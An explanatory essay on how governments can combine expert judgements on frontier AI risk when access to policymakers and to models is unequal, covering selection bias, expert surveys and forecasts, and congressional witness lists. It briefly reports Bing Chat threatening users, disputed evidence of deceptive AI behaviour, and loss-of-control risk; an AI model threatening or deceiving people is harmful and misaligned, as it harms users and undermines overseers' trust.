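# How Governments Should Combine Expert Views on AI Risk When Access Is Unequal

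## What does it mean to combine expert views, and how does unequal access distort them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop them. Governments must decide whether to require tests before a model's release, restrict who may use it, or leave the matter to the developers. These decisions depend partly on how dangerous the models are, and officials usually have to rely on others to judge that.

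The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from accidents, such as faulty code or misleading medical advice, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are harms to society from widespread use, such as lost jobs and people becoming less able to make their own choices. A virologist could be a leading authority on malicious use but have no expertise in systemic risks.

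The evidence for some AI risks is good. People have already been defrauded with AI-generated media, for example. But the evidence about risks from future capabilities comes from laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory, which specialists interpret differently. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Until there is conclusive data, ministers have to rely on judgement, and many public institutions lack the technical staff to make those judgements themselves.

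Combining expert views means turning many people's judgements into something a minister can use, such as a single probability, a range, or an account of who disagrees and why. The government first needs a rule for whose judgements should count on the question. Everyone who meets that rule makes up the expert population. The rule might admit anyone who has published research on AI safety, admit only people who have tested a frontier model, or include economists and biologists as well. Without a written rule, the government cannot tell whether the people it hears from are representative of the expert population.

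### How views reach policymakers

An advisory channel is any route by which an expert's view reaches a policymaker. Six matter most for frontier AI:

- A legislative hearing puts questions to witnesses whom the legislators choose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) announced one such session in the UK House of Commons, with the government's own AI Security Institute also on the list.
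- A scientific panel or advisory council gives a fixed group of members time to review the evidence, and somebody has to nominate them. Over 30 countries and international organisations did so for the *International AI Safety Report*.
- A public consultation lets anyone write in, although the few who do tend to be policy insiders who already have a voice in the capital, as Aaronson and Moreno (2025) observe in *Lost in Translation*.
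- A government technical institute employs its own specialists, who test models and brief ministers.
- Lobbying brings organised interests into private meetings with politicians and their staff.
- Personal contact covers the adviser, former colleague or friend whom a minister simply telephones.

De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, define lobbying as the private transfer of information between interest groups and politicians or their staff, and treat campaign contributions as a separate activity. The review *How Lobbying Matters* describes three ways lobbyists get results: exchanging money for access and influence, persuading officials with information, and mobilising citizens or coalitions. The second, informational lobbying, means influencing policymakers by supplying facts, analysis or draft texts. It can be honest and useful to the official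 who receives it, but it costs money even when none goes to a politician. In US federal figures from 2004, which de Figueiredo and Richter cite and which long predate the present AI industry, companies and trade associations accounted for over 84% of interest groups' lobbying spending, and membership groups organised around an issue or ideology accounted for 2%.

The channels overlap in practice. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that Matt Clifford was taking a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Clifford had also been an AI adviser to the Prime Minister. A minister who took his call would have trouble telling whether he was speaking as a former adviser, a public official or a company representative.

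### A worked example

Selection bias is the error that arises when the people a government hears from differ systematically from the expert population. This error can be large even when no one behaves badly, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose a country has 1,000 experts on frontier AI risk, of whom 200 work for companies and 800 for universities. On a disputed question, 160 of the company experts and 240 of the academics hold view A. Policymakers hear from 20% of the company experts but only 2.5% of the academics, because companies have public-affairs staff and know when each committee meets. Suppose also that the experts they hear from are typical of their group.

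| | Company experts | Academics | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert population | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Hold view A | 160 (80%) | 240 (30%) | 400 (40%) |
| Policymakers hear | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Of those, hold view A | 32 | 6 | 38 (63%) |

A view that 40% of the field holds appears to the minister to have 63% support, even though all 60 people may have given their honest opinion.

Hearing more experts through the same channels reduces the error that comes from chance, but not the error that comes from selection. If both rates doubled, policymakers would hear 80 company experts and 40 academics, of whom 64 and 12 hold view A. That is 76 out of 120, or 63% again. At five times the original rates, they would hear every company expert in the country and 100 academics, and 190 of those 300 hold view A, which is still 63%. If a lottery instead picked 60 of the 1,000 experts at random, the share holding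 view A would usually fall within about 12 points of the true 40%, and with 300 picks, within about 5.

The reason shows up in a short formula. Let p be each expert's chance of a hearing, and let y be 1 for an expert who holds view A and 0 for one who does not. The expected gap between the share among those heard and the true share is, to a close approximation,

error = Cov(p, y) / mean of p

where Cov, the covariance, measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. In the example the covariance is 0.014 and the average chance of a hearing is 0.06, which gives 0.233, the 23 points between 40% and 63%. Multiplying everyone's chance by the same factor raises the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so the error stays put. It disappears only when access has no connection with opinion. Had 40% of each group held view A, the company experts' eightfold advantage would have done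 no harm on this question, though it might on the next one.

The example generously assumes that the 20 academics the policymakers hear are representative of academics in general. If academics who held view A were more willing to travel to the capital, or better known to committee clerks, ten of the 20 might hold it instead of six, and the total would rise to 42 out of 60, or 70%. Reweighting the two groups to their true sizes, which a later section covers, would correct the imbalance between companies and universities but not the imbalance among the academics.

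View A could be alarm or reassurance. Company experts might play down the risks because their employers have products to sell, or they might worry more than academics do because they see the strongest models first. Anthropic is one reason not to assume that company experts play down the risks. In a letter to Parliament, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company notes that its chief executive publicly called in September 2026 for AI companies to "pace the frontier". Whether the error is toward alarm or reassurance on a given question depends on what the whole field thinks, and finding that out requires surveys.

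### Access to the models and the data

The 1,000 experts have unequal access to policymakers, and also to the models and internal data they need to make good judgements. These two inequalities need separate treatment because fixing one may not fix the other.

Developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up during its development and how it performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of this private, and that leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. An outside team can't rebuild such a model to check, since developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

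Outsiders who get access to a model get varying amounts of it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: how deeply an evaluator can probe the model, how much the company tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. Evaluators with black-box access, the shallowest kind, can only put questions to the model and read its outputs, while those with white-box access can also examine its internal workings and retrain it. As an example of limited time, the paper cites Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model that the testing organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate. Too little access in any of these respects makes an evaluator more likely to miss a dangerous capability and sincerely report that there is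 none.

Governments can also be among those with less access. In December 2026, the Foreign Office told Parliament in a written answer (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026) that the AI Security Institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". But in September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) had reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing there. Systems that a company uses only internally are even harder for governments to access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators need facts such as a system's capabilities and training compute to establish jurisdiction over it, but cannot compel a company to disclose those facts until they have jurisdiction. Laws in California and New York ease this problem somewhat by requiring large developers to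 file quarterly confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The two kinds of access can be far apart. In London in late 2026, the Commons business committee could invite almost any witness it liked, but it could not see the evidence that the best-informed witness had seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to White's letter, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration, though with substantial uncertainty. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came with a warning that the company had redacted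 a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. When the committee's chair asked for the full version, White refused, citing commercial sensitivity, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

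Outside reviewers do not always lose that much. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also for METR, Anthropic could veto or redact the text but redacted nothing. But their access was narrower to begin with, since they worked only from the company's internal risk report.

An expert can have access to inside information without access to policymakers, or the reverse. A safety researcher inside a company may know the internal test results but never meet a minister, while a professor on an advisory council meets ministers regularly but relies on published papers. Inviting more professors would widen the range of views but add no inside knowledge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports getting that knowledge through disclosure, third-party evaluation and protection for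 whistleblowers.

Even a perfectly drawn sample of experts would have somewhat distorted views, because the experts share distorted evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that companies disclose selectively, that researchers study what is easy to measure, and that industry funding is widespread in academic computer science. Their example of selective disclosure is Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Industry funding also makes any real division less clear than the one between the 200 and the 800 in the example.

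### Accuracy, spread and a fair hearing

The 63% in the example was wrong as a measure of expert opinion, and neither that figure nor the 40% shows whether view A is true. People who call for "better expert advice" may want any of three things, and a list of witnesses that suits one of them may not suit another.

One aim of combining expert views is to get the most accurate answer. For that, a government might do well to give company experts more weight than their numbers warrant if they have seen decisive internal data, and less if their employers' interests bias their judgement. Head counts matter little for accuracy. The proper test is to compare forecasts with what happens, which is mostly impossible for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

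Another purpose is to represent the spread of opinion, meaning how many experts hold each view, how strongly, and on what grounds. For this purpose, 40% is the right figure and 63% is wrong, but only under the stated rule for who counts as an expert. Suppose the rule admitted only people who had worked directly with frontier models, and these were all 200 company experts and 100 of the academics, 30 of whom held view A. Then 63% of the expert population would hold view A, and the same 60 experts would represent that population exactly. Some apparent disagreement also comes from wording. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned their experts in several rounds, partly so that people who had only understood a definition differently could revise their answers, leaving the real disagreements.

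The third aim, a fair hearing for each group, concerns procedure. Aaronson and Moreno apply this standard to public consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, which drew 326, 510 and 73 responses. They ask whether each government told people about the consultation, gave them enough background to respond, and showed that it had used their responses. They conclude that the governments did poorly on all three counts, a judgment that doesn't depend on whether the comments were right about the technology.

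Giving each group equal representation can also misrepresent the field as a whole. If a hearing in the invented country of 1,000 experts gave companies and universities 30 seats each, 24 of the company witnesses and 9 of the academics would hold view A. That is 33 out of 60, or 55%. Neither group could call the hearing one-sided, but it would still overestimate the field's support for view A by 15 points.

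## How far do experts disagree about the risks of frontier AI?

In the invented country, someone had counted all 1,000 experts and knew what each one thought. No real government has this information for frontier AI. The nearest substitutes are surveys, forecasting panels and Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing anonymous group results. To judge whether a hearing represents the field, an official needs the whole distribution of answers from these sources, because a median of 5% could come from a field that agrees on 5% or from one whose answers range from 0% to 70%.

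Among the experts officials are most likely to have heard of, estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe span nearly the full range. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 46% from the safety researcher Paul Christiano, and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) associates Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist and sceptic, with a figure of 0.01% or less. But these people were not all answering the same question, since many gave no time frame, and some meant extinction while others meant a permanent loss of human power. Their estimates also don't show how many of their colleagues hold similar views.

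### AI researchers

The largest body of evidence on extinction risk comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. That list was its sampling frame, the list from which a study invites or draws people. About 15% answered, or 2,778 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports their views. A random 1,321 of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzes the raw data and finds that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

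The gap between the survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2% comes from a minority with very high estimates. If ten experts answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 50 and 70%, their median would be 5% and their mean 15.8%. If the two most worried experts had not responded, the mean would have dropped to 4.75% and the median only to 3.5%. People can therefore quote the same survey accurately to sound alarming, by using the mean, or reassuring, by using the median. A later section compares formulas for pooling such answers.

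The labels "optimist" and "pessimist" oversimplify many of these researchers' views. About 68% thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share of researchers who put the probability at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but AI Impacts also recruited from six publication venues instead of two, which may explain part of the fall. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but was still preparing the results in late 2025, so its published figures describe opinion from more than three years ago.

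### AI risk specialists

A newer study, run by Saeri and colleagues from September to November 2025, used the Delphi method to survey a different population, 272 people who work on AI risk. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. They rated only those of the 24 risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. After each of the first two rounds, they saw histograms of the group's answers along with anonymous comments. All three rounds were completed by 214 participants.

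For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts on average gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% from weapons and cyberattacks, 18% from the centralisation of power, 16.6% from competition between developers and 12.8% from false information. These five risks had the highest average severity, but their scores all fell between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts still put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five of the 24 risks.

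Experts agreed closely on some questions about who is exposed to the risks. The researchers counted an item as agreed if at least 90% of answers lay within a point of the median and a clear majority were on the median itself. 81% of items with a median rating of "extremely vulnerable" passed this test, against 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers set no such test for the probability of catastrophe, but they report that experts diverged sharply on it. The published range of 16.9% to 26.4% around the figure for dangerous capabilities describes uncertainty about the group's average, so individual experts could lie much further apart.

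The experts also did not agree on what to worry about most. Each could name three top concerns, and the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which appeared on 26.8% of the lists. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5%.

The sample is narrow. Among those who stated a region, 79% were in North America or Europe and only 17 people were in Asia, despite China's large role in frontier AI. Among those who stated an employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4%, or nine people, at frontier AI companies. A government that relied on this study would learn a lot about the risk community's views but very little about those of developers' staff.

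### Forecasters and mixed panels

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times higher.

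*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy, and the institute also questions superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI advances before 2030, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

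| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Median | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | Grace and colleagues |
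| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The 2022 groups were small. Only 15 general existential-risk experts took part, and the 95% interval around their median ran from 1.9% to 14%, so the differences among the specialist groups could be due to chance. The gap between those 15 experts and the superforecasters is less likely to be, because the superforecasters' interval ended at 0.75%.

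In 2022, superforecasters differed from experts in their scepticism about extinction in particular, but they are not calmer about AI risk in general. In the 2026 wave, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters also expect human-level AI slightly sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050, if it arrives this century. They are also more hopeful about its effects, with about 70% expecting AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, against 57.5% of experts.

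### Who counts as an expert

These groups differ enough that the choice of which to ask can determine the result, and there is a case for each. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but Grace and colleagues caution that they may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape AI. Many also know little about the arguments over catastrophic risk, according to the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which found that experts' views varied partly with their exposure to those arguments.

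Safety specialists can reply that they have studied the question and the others have not, but people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to spend a career on them. A one-time survey can't separate the effect of reading about AI risk from differences in who chooses to read about it. AI Impacts' data also don't fit well with the simple explanation that people worry less because they haven't studied the risks. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

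Forecasters earned their track record on questions that are resolved within months or years, and nobody has a track record on extinction. Forecasters have misjudged even short-range AI questions. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task an AI model could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

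There is less data on social scientists. beSpacific's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports that the institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts and 38 accurate forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026, but the survey was about growth and jobs. The standing panel does ask economists about catastrophe, but its headline medians combine their answers with those of computer scientists, so the medians cannot show whether economists worry less.

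A government could reasonably use a different rule for each question, but it should choose each rule before it sees the answers, so that no one can pick the group whose median suits them.

### Who declines to answer

The formula for selection error in the previous section also applies to surveys, with each expert's chance of answering replacing their chance of being heard. If worried experts are more likely to answer, the survey overstates how worried experts are as a group.

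In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Christiano gives the example that worried researchers might be three times as likely to respond as the rest. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who got the general extinction question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction. If worried researchers were overrepresented to that degree, the true share would be about 23%. If the unworried were instead three times as likely to respond, it would be about 73%. Because 85% of the people on the list did not respond, the answers alone cannot rule out either figure.

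There are reasons to think the actual error is smaller. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. An informal and very small poll suggested that perhaps one in ten non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. If all of those had answered 0%, and the other non-respondents had resembled the people who answered, the mean would have been lower, but the median would still have been 5% because so many researchers gave exactly that figure.

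The known differences in response rates could have led the survey to understate worry as well as exaggerate it. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Women responded at 66% of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

A larger sample does not make up for a low response rate. AI Impacts points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that was 53% larger than its own but had a response rate of 4%. A high response rate can also mislead if it leaves out an earlier stage of selection. For a 2024 poll of American adults, the Pew Research Center got answers from 91% of the panel members it contacted, but the response rate fell to 3% when it included people who had refused to join the panel or had left it. Similarly, 79% of participants in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi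 study stayed for all three rounds, but only 20% of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track took part at all. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, for which there is no response rate.

Surveys open to anyone can give very different results from surveys of invited respondents. The audience at a public Harvard event answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% before the talks began. The audience members were not experts, and the years between the two surveys and small changes in the question may also explain part of the gap. In AI Digest's online forecasting survey for 2025, about three-quarters of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, according to Epoch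 AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, 38% put it at 10% or more.

### How wording moves the numbers

AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents one of three extinction questions. The median answer to the general version was 5%. The median was 10% for a narrower version, which asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, since losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

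The way a question is asked also affects the answer. When researchers divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for the worst outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% they gave when asked about extinction directly. Forecasts of dates vary even more. Researchers gave 2047 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when asked about every occupation. Researchers asked for the year matching a given probability put the task milestone 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

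Differences in how studies define catastrophe produce still larger gaps. Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study put the risk from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, while earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The tournaments counted only events that killed around 800 million people or more, whereas a $100 billion loss was enough in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues had to raise their original threshold of $10 billion because cybercrime already costs so much each year.

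A survey report can also misstate the question experts answered. In its 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. An expert certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected 23% of panelists to call it rapid. The institute later corrected the wording.

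### Facts, timing and values

Some of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Two experts might both accept the panel's median estimates of a 2% chance of catastrophe this century after slow progress and a 10% chance after rapid progress. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 60%, and both ignore anything in between, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 6.8%. At a hearing, they would seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is, though they disagree only about its pace. A few more years of evidence on AI capabilities might bring their estimates closer.

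Other disputes concern facts that are harder to observe. Members of the standing panel differed over whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. In the Delphi study, some experts thought deceptive AI behaviour was well demonstrated, while others denied that AI systems have goals of their own. Experts can base estimates of cybercrime on past losses, but they have no comparable record for AI that pursues its own aims. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks of the second kind.

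Experts' values can affect their answers even to questions that seem factual. The Delphi study's scale placed a global democratic collapse on the same level as a million deaths, and the team admits that some people would compare it to 100 million. Two experts who expected the same events but disagreed about that comparison might therefore distribute the 100 points differently. Values play a more obvious part in the question of who should be responsible for preventing harm, and the team classes disagreement about it as largely normative. For example, more data would not settle whether a company that supplies computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI agents do to each other.

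Experts can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about the probability of extinction, for which estimates run from 0% to 70%. In AI Impacts' survey, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Respondents were split on the pace of AI progress: 35% would have felt most optimistic with slower progress, 27% with the current speed and 39% with faster progress. A minister who heard only the extinction estimates would miss the broad support for safety research, and hearing only about that support would not prepare them for the disagreement over speed.

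### How much of the spread is visible

There is good evidence that published AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction or disempowerment, but it is much less certain whether most of them put it at 10% or higher. Even if those who did were three times as likely as others to answer the AI Impacts survey, they would still make up more than a fifth of the researchers invited. If the bias were equally strong in the other direction, more than a quarter of those invited would still put the risk below 10%. A channel that tells ministers that researchers agree the risk is above 10%, or agree it is below, therefore misrepresents their views, at least as of 2023.

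Opinion may have shifted since then, though results from the standing panel suggest that most individuals change their views slowly. The same participants rated how important AI would be to society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, first in summer 2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

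The largest gap in the evidence is the views of staff at frontier companies, who see the strongest models first. AI Impacts' survey can include their researchers only if they publish at the venues it samples from, and the Delphi study included only nine people from these companies, too few to show how company staff differ among themselves.

An official who asks a chatbot for the expert view will see much less disagreement than the surveys show. In November 2026, Kauk put AI Impacts' general extinction question to 241 language models. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat what people have written and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among humans.

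## Who gets heard when governments ask about AI?

Surveys can show what experts think, but selection error also depends on whom governments hear from, and governments keep partial records of that. Legislatures publish witness lists, some governments list ministers' meetings with outsiders, and agencies post the comments they receive. These records usually include a speaker's employer but seldom their opinion. They can show that one group has far better access than another, but not whether that access distorts what a minister hears.

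### Witnesses before Congress

The longest record comes from the United States. Ban, Park and You classified the affiliations of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 in *How Are Politicians Informed?* Of the witnesses whose affiliation was known, 25% came from federal agencies, 17% from corporations, trade associations and farm groups, 8.45% from think tanks and universities, and 2.3% from labour unions. Business therefore had about two witnesses for every one from research.

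These categories group people who would disagree with each other. A university witness on AI, for example, might be an engineer with a start-up or a lawyer who wants to ban the start-up's product. Ban and colleagues do not treat affiliation as a stand-in for ideology, because earlier research found wide ideological differences among groups of the same type.

Congressional committee staff look for witnesses, and the chair makes the final choice. Since 1970, House and Senate rules have also let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Some chairs want a range of views, while others want one view argued well. The number of witnesses peaked in 1977 and 1978, when House committees heard 29,665, and Congress now hears roughly a fifth as many as it did then.

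An expert's chance of being invited to testify depends on whether there is a bill yet. When a hearing has no bill attached, committees give a larger share of the places to officials, researchers and corporations. Once there is a bill, the witness list gets longer and more varied, and unions, trade associations and membership groups get a larger share. Ban and colleagues attribute this to chairs wanting to learn about the subject before there is a bill, and wanting to know who will support or oppose the bill once there is one. If AI follows the same pattern, university researchers and companies are more likely to be heard before the law is written than after.

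Elections also affect who testifies at hearings. When the president and the House majority come from different parties, the share of witnesses from federal agencies falls by 2.6 percentage points, while the share from think tanks and universities rises by two points, from an average of 9.3%. The drop in agency witnesses is concentrated in hearings on subjects the president cares about. An agency scientist can therefore be left out of a hearing for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

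That loss may leave the committee with less analytical testimony. Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House testimony and found that officials and researchers used the highest proportion of them. The gap is modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use about 32 more of these words than an ordinary citizen. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the analysis.

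The most useful finding for AI concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress set up in 1972 to advise it on emerging technologies. A new Republican majority in the House cut off its funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared how witness lists changed at the two House committees that had used the office most, Energy and Commerce and the science committee, with how they changed at other committees over the same years. The two committees' share of witnesses from think tanks and universities had averaged 7.3% before the closure, and it fell by at least 24%, or nearly two percentage points, relative to the others, which suggests that the committees did not make up for the loss by inviting more outside scientists.

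A likely reason is that the office's staff knew the scientists. They had helped committees sort through the research and judge between experts who disagreed. The Republican leadership also cut committee staff, who arrange hearings, that year, so few people were left to do the same work. Because the affected group had only two committees, some other change in 1995 could explain part of the fall. But the result fits the view that a legislature needs in-house expertise to find outside experts.

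### The Senate's AI hearings

Ban and colleagues' data end in 2018, before frontier AI became a subject for hearings. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Leach concludes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, although the paper's appendix names 21 people. The labels in that appendix allow several different answers:

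| Who counts as industry | Witnesses out of 21 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only people whose sole label is the technology industry | 8 | 38% |
| Also two professors with a second, industry label | 10 | 48% |
| Also an AI ethics researcher with an industry label | 11 | 52% |
| Also two people with a "formerly industry" label | 13 | 62% |

Bengio, one of the two professors in the second row, signed a 2023 open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. William Saunders, in the last row, had left OpenAI and came to the Senate as a critic of the company. Counting these two as the voice of industry because of their employment history would misrepresent their opinions.

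The choice of witnesses could also tilt a session toward alarm. The three witnesses at the second hearing were unusually worried. Bengio and Russell had both signed the letter, and Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is well above the median in the survey of researchers that AI Impacts ran later in 2023. At the fifth hearing, on election deepfakes, three of the four witnesses ran technology companies and the fourth was a state official.

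Leach focuses mainly on what people said. In 15 hours of testimony, Leach found three assumptions that companies and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies building it serve American values. Caveats were sometimes lost. Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

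Blumenthal may have got this idea from Altman or a newspaper, or he may have already believed it. Leach searched the transcripts for industry's framing but had no measure of what the senators thought beforehand. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, an academic who wanted a pause.

### The Insight Forums

While these hearings were going on, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer hosted nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. Fortune (2023) reported 165 guests in total, from technology companies, universities, investment firms, unions, government agencies, trade associations and civil society.

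The first forum drew the most criticism. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described a guest list of mainly industry figures with "a sliver of civil society groups". Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the companies could lobby Congress there with nobody to challenge them. Martin Heinrich, one of the hosts, replied that the senators would listen to a range of perspectives.

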